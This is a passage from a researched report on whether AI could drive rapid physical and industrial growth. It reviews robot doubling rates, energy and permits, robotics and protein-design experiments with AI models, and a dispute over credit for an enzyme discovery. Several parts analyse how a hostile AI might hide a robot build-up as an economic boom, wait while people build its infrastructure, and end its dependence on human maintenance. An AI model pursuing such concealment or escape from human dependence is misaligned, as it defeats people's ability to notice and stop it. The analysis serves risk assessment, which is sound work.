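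AI may also turn out to be able to do all but a few tasks. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move into the remaining jobs. This is right if those jobs are easy to learn. If the last task is repairing the equipment that makes computer chips, former lorry drivers would need some years of training before they could help much.

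The remaining tasks matter even more for safety than for growth. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so the economy could become very large while still depending on people for something essential. An AI would face the maintenance problem for as long as that dependence lasted.

### Ore, energy and permits

Robot factories need raw materials, and copper prices would rise if every manufacturer wanted copper at once. Davidson and Hadshar answer that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. This fairly describes the industrial era, but for most of earlier history the supply of good land limited how far populations and economies could grow.

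Binder's reply uses numbers and is more convincing. Mining accounts for only about 1% of American output, so even if extraction became several times more expensive, the whole economy would slow only a little. The reply is less complete for the first few years, because a new mine takes time to open no matter how much its owner spends, and a system that doubled every year would need twice as many mines every year.

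Energy seems a more serious constraint. Making steel, chips and new power plants would take much more of it than running the robots. If a humanoid were as efficient as a human body, it would use about 100 watts, so a billion of them would need 100 gigawatts, less than 1% of the energy people used in 1998. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas could last much longer, but burning them would damage the climate. At present costs, an economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would double in closer to two years than one.

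Solar power also limits how fast such factories could grow. With current technology, a solar panel takes roughly a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture consumed, so a factory complex that relied entirely on its own panels could not double faster than that. This is a good reason to doubt very short doubling times in the early years, but the limit is not permanent. No law of physics fixes the period at a year, and some water plants double their mass in a few days using sunlight alone.

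Governments could refuse permission for the factories or the mines. Binder thinks this would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent one, because the profits would be enormous and a country that banned the robots would watch its rivals get richer. The argument is fairly persuasive that some country would eventually allow them, but weaker about speed, because the first to do so would begin with only its own industry and whatever others agreed to sell it. Rules and organisation clearly make some difference to speed already, since builders in China and the West use much the same concrete and steel, but take six to nine months in China and two years or more in the West.

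### Learning curves and fruit flies

The accelerating examples also depend on how quickly robots become easier to make. The learning rates come from industries that human engineers improved, and very capable AI might learn more from each doubling. But a factory that costs half as much may still take eight months to build, because the ground has to settle, the concrete has to harden and the machines have to arrive in the right order. Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that halving the cost doubles the growth rate may therefore overestimate growth, even if costs fall as they expect.

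A constant learning rate also cannot continue forever. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, starting from one doubling a year, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something would have to slow growth before then. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10<sup>14</sup> humanoids, about a billion times as many as people have ever made. Using the learning rates, they calculate that the doubling time at that point would be a few hours in their middle estimate and less than a second in their most aggressive one. A factory can't copy itself in less than a second, so in the most aggressive case the learning curve must have failed long before. They acknowledge that factories, machines and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

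They also take evidence from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double. Forethought researchers also discuss the case for weekly doubling times, and the natural resources that might prevent them, in Davidson and MacAskill's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

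Organisms show that fairly complicated things can reproduce this quickly. But a fruit fly starts with rotting fruit, in which other organisms have already made the sugars and proteins it needs, much as von Neumann's automaton starts in a reservoir of ready-made parts. A robot economy would have to start with ore and sunlight, and Davidson and Hadshar themselves doubt that anything as simple as a fly could rebuild modern industry. Biology doesn't set an upper limit on speed either, since evolution didn't select for the fastest possible factory. The comparison makes doubling times of weeks look possible in principle for very advanced technology, but it is little help in predicting what the first automated factories would do.

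### How much warning people would have

A molecular replicator that doubled every hour might leave people a day or two to respond. With ordinary robots, they would probably have years, at least at first. Nobody could hide 110 million square feet of new factories, and Binder expects the prices of machinery and construction work to rise noticeably early on. An AI or government building a robot army this way would have to do it in full view of its opponents or persuade them that the robots were for something else.

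That second option might not be difficult, because the factories could be making useful things the whole time. The early signs of a dangerous build-up would look like an economic boom, which most people would welcome. Counting robots would show how much physical capacity existed, but not the goals of whoever controlled it. An AI that followed Karnofsky's strategy of waiting would have no reason to interfere while people built everything it needed.

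Acceleration would also shorten the later stages of the warning time most. Suppose someone becomes concerned when there are ten million robots, 1% of the eventual billion. If the number doubles every year, nearly seven years remain. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, just over two years remain, which is about as long as it takes to build one ordinary factory in the West and often less than parliaments need to pass and enforce a law.

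Faster growth would also increase the disadvantage of responding late. Binder notes that a two-year head start means four times the production if output doubles every year. If output doubled every three months, the same head start would mean 256 times the production. Davidson and Hadshar accordingly worry that a fast industrial explosion could give one country a decisive military advantage. They also worry that it would let a hostile AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many of the ways it might do so require new physical infrastructure.

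These speeds would make the maintenance problem easier for an AI to solve. If its servers and spare parts lasted five years, a small self-sufficient base that doubled every year could grow 32-fold in that time. But the AI would first need such a base, and nothing in the production data suggests that one exists. People still make the reducers, run the chip plants and repair the arms. Until machines can do all of that, people can stop the growth by withholding a single part.

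A government could benefit well before that point, because it could order people to do the remaining work. Binder argues that rulers have had to take citizens into account because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would remove this need. Drexler had the same fear in 1986. In this form of disempowerment, a few people keep control and everyone else loses it. It could happen almost as easily if the number of robots doubled every two years as if it doubled every year.

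## Experiments in which AI models operate and design machines

If Binder is right, an AI that could do every remote job would also be good at controlling a body. Researchers have begun to test this by connecting general-purpose AI models to robots. The models have become very quick at writing software for a robot but are still poor at controlling its movements. Robotics companies train separate models for movement, which work well on short, familiar jobs and much less well on long or unfamiliar ones.

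### Project Fetch

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams and gave each team a four-legged robot. None of the eight was a robotics expert. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other had only the internet. Each team had to get its robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the team had written, and finally with nobody steering (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025).

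The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest connection method because some of the advice online was wrong, and returned to it only after the organisers gave a hint. The team without Claude was quicker at some other tasks, including the control program, but its program showed the operator only occasional still pictures, while the program made with Claude showed live video.

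Neither team's robot brought the ball back by itself. The team with Claude got its robot to find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but the robot didn't push it accurately enough to return it. That team also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

Before the experiment, Anthropic tested whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone, but it could not even connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase from June 2026, in which the newer Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. The model went through the tasks three times.

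Both human teams had completed four of these tasks. The team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181, while Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds. Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as the team with Claude, and much of its code worked on the first try.

The model still didn't bring the ball back. It could place the robot behind the ball and line it up, but it pushed too clumsily. People using the controller had managed to bring the ball back after some practice, because they could see it drifting off course and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

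The result is good evidence that a model can connect to a robot someone has bought and program it much faster than beginners can. A practised roboticist would also have been much faster than the two teams, so the 38-fold and 19-fold differences are weak evidence of how Opus 4.7 compares with an expert. Anthropic ran both phases with its own staff and model, so a result this striking needs independent replication.

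The ball task fits the formula that separated thinking time from rounds of experiment. Connecting to a camera mostly takes thinking, and the model cut that time enormously. Returning a ball requires repeatedly pushing it and seeing where it goes, and faster thinking helps much less with that.

### Without ready-made movement software

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models control of several robots, mostly simulated, and varied how much help the models had with movement. Unlike in Project Fetch, the models sometimes had to work out how to move each leg.

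When the models directed a simulated arm one movement at a time, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Legged robots need corrections about 83 times a second to keep their balance, and the language models could supply only one every few seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulated legged robots while the models worked out each response, so those scores are a best case.

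The robot arm scores changed a lot with small changes in the equipment. One addition was a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to identify an object and find its distance. This raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. A model that fails with one set of tools may therefore do much better with another, so these scores may not show the most a model can do.

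These tests also give a little evidence on whether more capable systems need fewer physical trials, which matters to the dispute over nanotechnology. In one test, a model had to plan a route along an L-shaped corridor from a map, with no camera to help it correct its course on the way. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, while the Claude Opus models needed several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs. Proponents of Yudkowsky's argument would have predicted the first result but not the second. Both results are weak evidence about nanotechnology, because a simulated corridor is very different from a new kind of molecular machine.

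### How a model turns images into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes those commands as a special kind of language, which is why methods that work for text can work for movement. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them steered by people.

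A detailed example comes from Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, who work at the start-up Physical Intelligence. Their model works in a loop:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including a few frames from the preceding seconds, and sensors report the position of the robot's joints.
2. A network with about four billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, combines these with an instruction such as "peel vegetables" and an immediate step such as "pick up the peeler".
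3. A smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next 50 movement commands, which is one second of movement on most of the robots.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model plans again from new images.

Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

log *π*(*a* | *o*, *C*)

Here *a* is the movement a robot made in a recording, *o* is what its cameras and joint sensors registered just before, *C* is the prompt, and *π* is the probability the model assigns to that movement. The model learns to imitate the recordings.

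Imitation causes problems when the recordings include bad work. Ai and colleagues still wanted to use failures and clumsy attempts, because these show the model a wider range of situations. They labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When they run the model, they always ask for a quality of five and no mistakes. A separate network can also draw a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, to show details that are hard to put into words, such as how to grip a fridge handle.

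### Strange kitchens, long jobs and light bulbs

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using sequences of three to six instructions. They describe its success rate as high, and it did much better than the company's earlier models. The same model could make espresso, fold boxes and peel vegetables, roughly matching models that the company had trained specifically for those jobs. It also folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which its training data included no laundry folding. It did this about as well as expert human operators did when they first tried to steer that robot.

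People still supplied much of the know-how for new tasks. To get π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person talked it through the steps, and the developers could then train a planner on that coaching. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes a researcher as saying that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded only 5% of the time. After about half an hour spent rewording the instructions, it succeeded 95% of the time. The robot could evidently already make the movements, but it needed a person to work out the right instructions.

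The table gives success rates from other work published in 2026. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) introduces VLAct and tests it on real robots. The Gemini Robotics 2 figures are Google DeepMind's own, as quoted in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movement. The remaining rows are for π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025, a year before π0.7. They come from *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which adds a written memory to π0.5, and from *Embodied Interpretability* (2026).

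| Job | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short, familiar jobs with one arm | VLAct | 92.5% |
| Jobs needing two arms | VLAct | 72% |
| Precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper | Gemini Robotics 2 | 89.6% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand | Gemini Robotics 2 | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb with the same hand | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Household tasks in simulated kitchens | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4% |
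| Picking up and placing an object with a real robot | π0.5 with memory | 55% |
| Placing four packages in a row, in simulation | π0.5 with memory | 12.5% |
| Tasks absent from training | π0.5 | 24% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models fairly, but they show reasonably clearly that success rates fall when a job has many steps, requires fingers or differs from the training data. Long jobs are hard partly because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

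The real-robot figures are rough because the samples are small. VLAct had ten attempts at each task, and nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. Larger tests are slow because a real robot can't run faster than real time. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark designed so that other laboratories can repeat it cheaply, took more than 20 hours for some 800 runs, which still covered each version of each task only once per model.

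Tests in simulation are quicker than tests on real robots but can overstate a model's ability. *MMaDA-VLA* (2026) reports 98% success on a popular simulated benchmark and 83 to 93% on four real tasks. Most of the real robot's failures were simple handling errors, such as gripping badly at narrow openings, not pulling a drawer out far enough, or stacking tall cups so that they wobbled.

### Can the planner find its way to the butter?

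Many robots use a language model to plan and a VLA to move. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs, tested the planner by itself. The robot was small and wheeled, with no arms, so it needed no VLA. The language model could drive, turn, take photographs, choose a point on a map and send messages. Its job was to deliver butter to someone in an office.

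Six models each tried every task five times. Three people who did not already know the building did the same tasks remotely with the same tools.

| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
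| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Do a whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 40%, compared with 95% for people. With only five attempts per task, one success adds 20 points to a task's score. Sharrock and colleagues think its 60% for route planning was luck, because the model kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and drifted round the corner by accident. On another task, Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far one way and then too far the other while looking for the butter, reported that it was lost and stopped searching.

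All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a baseline rather than a description of current systems. The newer models that Berman and colleagues tested still had trouble navigating. In an informal trial, every model failed to steer a real robot dog once around an office corridor. Some missed a turn, and others took a turn and then doubled back. One model steered the robot straight into a bin that it had classified as safely to one side.

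A harder test with newer models gave better results. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether 15 models could write software that lets a drone find and follow a person in an office. The job was split into five parts, and each model's software was compared with software that Andon Labs staff had written with AI help. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's software on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on only three parts on average. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the staff's did. But its map of the office was poor, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

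Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models do a task reliably about six months after they first manage it. If that holds for other machines, a single demonstration is fairly good evidence that the task will be routine a year later, at least if a model can practise it in simulation.

Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. On familiar kitchen tasks, the pair did worse than MolmoAct alone because the supervisors kept overruling good movements. The supervisors were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, and with Mythos Preview supervising, it completed a significant share of the attempts. Testing a language model by itself could therefore badly understate what it would do with a competent movement model attached.

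### Programming a machine and designing one

People had designed and built every robot in these tests. The models came closest to engineering when they designed controllers. Berman and colleagues gave models four hours to train a controller for a simulated legged robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements and keeps those that earn a high score. People provided the training software and the computer, and the model chose what to reward, what kind of network to use and how long to train it. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 consistently produced the best controllers, although no model's controller could make the humanoid stand up.

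*Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes another partial case, in which AI wrote the software for a drone's command station. The paper suggests that AI might not yet have been ready to write the separate, low-level program that keeps a drone stable.

Design mistakes in software are unusually easy to correct, because a computer can test a program thousands of times in an afternoon and copy it for free. Physical machines are harder to get right, since a part such as a gearbox has to work despite friction, dust and small machining errors. A benchmark on computer-aided design can check whether a model's drawing has the right dimensions, but even a perfect score would not show that the part works. In a better test, a model would design a complete machine and people would build it exactly as drawn, then count how many versions it took to get one that worked and how many of the corrections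 came from people.

Anthropic distinguishes between controlling existing hardware and designing new hardware. Ilie and colleagues say more research is needed on whether models can design robotic systems. They add that it would be unwise to rule this out, given how recently models began building their own software tools. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but models learned to program with the help of almost instant feedback from computers, which a workshop can't provide.

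### Whether a robot's model recognises danger

An ordinary safety sensor can stop a robot arm before it hits someone, but it won't stop the arm from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Recognizing this hazard takes some understanding of what bowls and stoves are. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this sort of understanding. The first version appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), along with a method for generating written rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations.

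*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the second version of the benchmark, which draws on real injuries. A typical question describes a scene and asks which injury is most likely. Others ask how serious an injury would be or what an action would lead to. The benchmark also includes generated videos and tasks that test whether a model respects physical limits.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that extra training in reasoning produced the best results so far at obeying safety constraints. The models still had weaknesses in handling images and video and in respecting the limits of the robot's own body. Small models and those with little time to compute typically did worse, which is a problem because a robot beside a person needs an answer quickly.

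Google has since added a test of whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says the company's newest planner stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it only once the area is clear. These are a developer's statements about its own product, though an outside laboratory could quite easily check whether the robot stops for a person.

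A model can also recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it because it controls its robot badly. In the Butter-Bench experiments, a model trying to warn people about some stairs drove its robot closer to photograph them, and the robot went over the edge.

A high ASIMOV score would be evidence that an AI can avoid accidents and respond safely to careless or openly harmful requests. It would offer much less reassurance about an AI with a harmful goal, because causing injuries requires the same knowledge of how people get hurt as avoiding them.

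### What the experiments reach among the five steps

The strongest evidence is that models can connect to unfamiliar hardware. This used to stop both people and models, but Opus 4.7 did it in minutes. A model that cannot move a robot arm well may also be able to rent another model that can, since Physical Intelligence announced a trial service in October 2026 that lets customers run its models on their own robots. But researchers in these experiments gave the models permission and, in Project Fetch, plugged in the cable, so the experiments don't test whether an AI could get physical access without permission.

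The evidence on design covers only software. The drone and butter robot experiments show that models can sometimes get a machine to the right place within one building, at low speed, with people standing by to rescue it.

A robot that inserts a part correctly nine times in ten could be quite useful for fabrication, because it can try again and only one working copy is needed. The same failure rate would be a serious problem for scaling, because thousands of robots would jam, drop parts and need someone to intervene. Anthropic's index of US job tasks, which Anthropic and Andon Labs mention alongside the drone results, suggests that robots are still far from widespread use. They can already do about three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of them.

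An industrial explosion would also need machines that can do repairs. Repairing a power station or chip plant involves long jobs, awkward places and faults that nobody has recorded before. These robots fail most often on long or unfamiliar jobs.

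## Experiments in which AI models design molecules and direct laboratories

Laboratory work is easier for robots than household work, because it is repetitive and people lay out the bench for them. Proponents of the nanotechnology scenario also expect an AI to start with molecules. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler recalls predicting in 1981 that protein design would open a path to molecular machinery able to hold reactive molecules in exact positions. Progress was then disappointing for 40 years, until deep learning removed the bottleneck in design. He adds that "the chain of required developments remains long", running from systems of engineered proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck in those developments too, and AI to determine the pace of progress.

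AI models have designed proteins, chosen experiments for a laboratory to run and searched databases for unknown molecules. The results largely support Drexler's claims about protein design. They fit less well with his view of what limits progress, because making and testing the molecules usually took much longer than designing them.

### How a computer designs a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, so nobody can find a useful one by trying them all.

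Structure prediction works out a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold learned to do this from protein shapes that laboratories had measured, and it compares related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as a protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change at one has to fit a change at the other. The program combines many such clues to estimate where each atom goes.

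Generative design works in the opposite direction, from a wanted shape or function to a sequence. One common method is diffusion. Developers add random noise to known protein structures and train a network to remove it, and the trained network can then turn pure noise into a new structure. A typical project has five steps:

1. The designer specifies a goal, such as a patch on another molecule that the protein should grip.
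2. The diffusion model starts with random positions and refines them into a plausible backbone.
3. A second model proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into that backbone.
4. A structure predictor estimates the shape of each sequence, and the designer discards those that come out wrong.
5. A laboratory makes the remaining proteins and measures whether they work.

The first four steps need only a computer. The fifth is still necessary because the predictor can be wrong, especially about proteins unlike those it was trained on, and because a protein with the right shape may not work as intended.

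### How many designs work

The easiest job for a designed protein is to stick to a chosen target, as an antibody does. Such proteins are called binders. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design binders against a variety of targets as well as or better than leading human experts. For one target, 40% of the designs by Claude Mythos Preview worked, compared with 3.7% of those by human entrants in an earlier contest, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

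These are the company's own figures. The contest also took place earlier, and its entrants may have had weaker design software, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Claude would do against an expert with the same tools. High success rates are not unique to Claude. In *Arc Discoveries*, Collison reports up to 22% for Germinal, a program that designs antibody candidates. He co-founded the Arc Institute, whose research he is describing, so this figure isn't independent either.

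A simple formula shows how much a better success rate saves:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that a design works, and *n* is the number of designs a laboratory must test to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If *p* is 3.7%, the laboratory must test about 80 designs; if it is 22%, about 12; and if it is 40%, six. The formula assumes that the designs fail independently, which is optimistic when one program made them all.

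This is some of the best evidence so far that more capable systems need fewer physical trials, at least for binders. But a laboratory can test 80 designs side by side, so testing only six mostly makes the round cheaper. It shortens the project only if it makes a second round unnecessary.

Enzymes are harder to design than binders because they have to hold a molecule and change it. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, led a team that used AI to design a new protein that binds to DNA and cuts it. The team published the work in *Science*, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. The enzyme belongs to a natural family called TnpB, which biologists think is the ancestor of the CRISPR system. The result shows that AI can help design a working enzyme, but it doesn't show how often such designs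 succeed.

Drexler's path would require proteins to work together as a machine, with parts that grip, move and let go in the right order. Suppose a machine needs ten new parts and each design has a 40% chance of working. If an AI designed all ten and had them assembled without testing, they would all work about once in 9,500 attempts. If it first tested six versions of each part separately, it would have a 62% chance of finding a working version of all ten. The machine could still fail, because parts that work alone may interfere with each other.

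### A laboratory that runs in a loop

In an autonomous laboratory, software proposes a batch of experiments, robots run them, instruments measure the results, and the software uses those results to plan the next batch.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-open cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had to reduce the cost of making a green fluorescent protein. A machine can work out how much of this protein a mixture contains from how brightly it glows.

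In each round, GPT-5 designed mixtures, and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't make. Robots at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston made the rest, usually left them to react for about 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on what it had learned, and designed the next batch.

Over six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, roughly 30,000 of them in the six main rounds. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which another group had published in August 2025. The new mixture also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

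Smith and colleagues describe the human role as mainly preparing ingredients and loading and unloading the machines. Their own account shows that people did rather more than that:

- Ginkgo staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots.
- In the first round, identical mixtures gave yields that often differed by more than 40%. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, and people reformulated some of the ingredients and tested them by hand. The typical variation then fell to 17%.
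- People bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.
- Before the fourth round, people improved the cell extract and the DNA that encodes the protein.
- People retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests.

GPT-5 also received new resources in the fourth round, including internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the $698 record. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* credits GPT-5 with setting a new record within three rounds of getting them. Nobody can tell how much of the gain was due to GPT-5, because the improvements to the extract and DNA arrived at about the same time.

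Another part of the saving apparently came from the set-up. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the robots normally added the same amount of each to every mixture, less than the earlier recipe used. GPT-5's choices affected the other ingredients and the yield, which also has a large effect on the cost per gram. Smith and colleagues compared their result with the published recipe, but a comparison with a standard optimisation program running on the same robots would have been a better test of what GPT-5 added.

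GPT-5's designs were badly flawed for only two of the 480 plates of mixtures in the main rounds. For one of them, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars and produced no protein. The checking program probably helped keep this number low, because the team asked for twice as many designs as it needed, to allow for rejections.

The best recipes may also be specialised. When Smith and colleagues used one of them to make twelve other proteins, only six were abundant enough to show up in a standard test.

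The experiment is good evidence that a language model can direct thousands of useful experiments when the ingredients, equipment and measure of success are ready. None of these would be ready for a new kind of molecular machine. Somebody would have to invent a way to tell whether the machine worked, and the same problem ended Moriarty's attempt to build with diamond.

### Novices at the bench

An AI can also get laboratory work done by instructing a person. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help people with little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks chosen to resemble work that worries biosecurity experts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use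 only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts, but no scientific guidance from staff.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The results are statistically compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

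Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate reduction in the chance of success, no effect, and more than a doubling. The group with AI also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, so the models probably helped somewhat.

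The participants' records suggest why the help was so limited. On one task, people using the models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong technical answers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, people without AI had become more confident that it would have helped them, while people who had used it had become less so.

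The trial tested models from mid-2025, and some abilities, such as connecting to a robot, have improved a lot since then. Laboratory advice may not have improved as much, because mistakes in laboratory technique can take days to show, whereas a wrong connection produces an error message at once. Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to find out.

The participants' inexperience also makes it hard to apply the result to an AI acting alone. Novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and they lack manual skill. An AI that hired a professional laboratory would avoid most of those problems, but it would depend on people who understood the work much better than novices and might question it. An AI that used robots would depend on how well they could do the same manual work. The trial is useful evidence of how much AI helped beginners in 2025, but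 it provides hardly any evidence about either arrangement.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria. It includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a long series of repeated DNA sequences. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd series of repeats.

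Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database for interesting examples of these enzymes. They found more than 200,000, examined about 3,500 more closely and chose the best 20. One copy noticed the repeats, measured their spacing and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work and found that the virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, whose function is still unknown.

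Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already found essentially the same thing in years of unpublished work. The group had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told reporters that Claude had access to some of his project files and messages, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He also said the overlap includes the same genes in the same viruses.

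In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says information about his work might have reached Claude through training. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing knowledge and human guidance than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he couldn't prove it. Anthropic has denied using his work.

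The available evidence supports parts of both accounts. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that records of the search show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats for itself. This is fairly good evidence that no scientist pointed it to the answer. It is weaker evidence that training didn't help, because a model that had learned something relevant earlier might examine a sequence more closely without mentioning this in its notes. Searching Claude's training data for Mestre's unpublished work could help settle the matter, but outsiders can't do that.

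People narrowed the search. Scientists chose the enzyme family, and Mestre says experts had already prepared the data. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein notes that four of the six people who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise key features of the system around it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

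Anthropic's next project produced more laboratory evidence and a similar disagreement over credit. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures in animal cells, and their purpose is unknown. In November 2026, the company reported using Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the vault protein in bacteria and viruses. Researchers put candidate genes into bacteria. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026).

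Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money. Another biologist, Edward Marcotte, thought the search results were unsurprising because earlier work had suggested the same thing. He considered the laboratory proof that the particles form to be the real advance.

These disputes matter less to the argument about physical danger than to the scientists involved. Even if Claude found both systems without help, they already existed in nature, so it didn't have to design anything that worked. The enzyme project mainly shows that AI can search for useful parts much faster than people. Anthropic estimates that a similar analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

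### More designs than anyone can test

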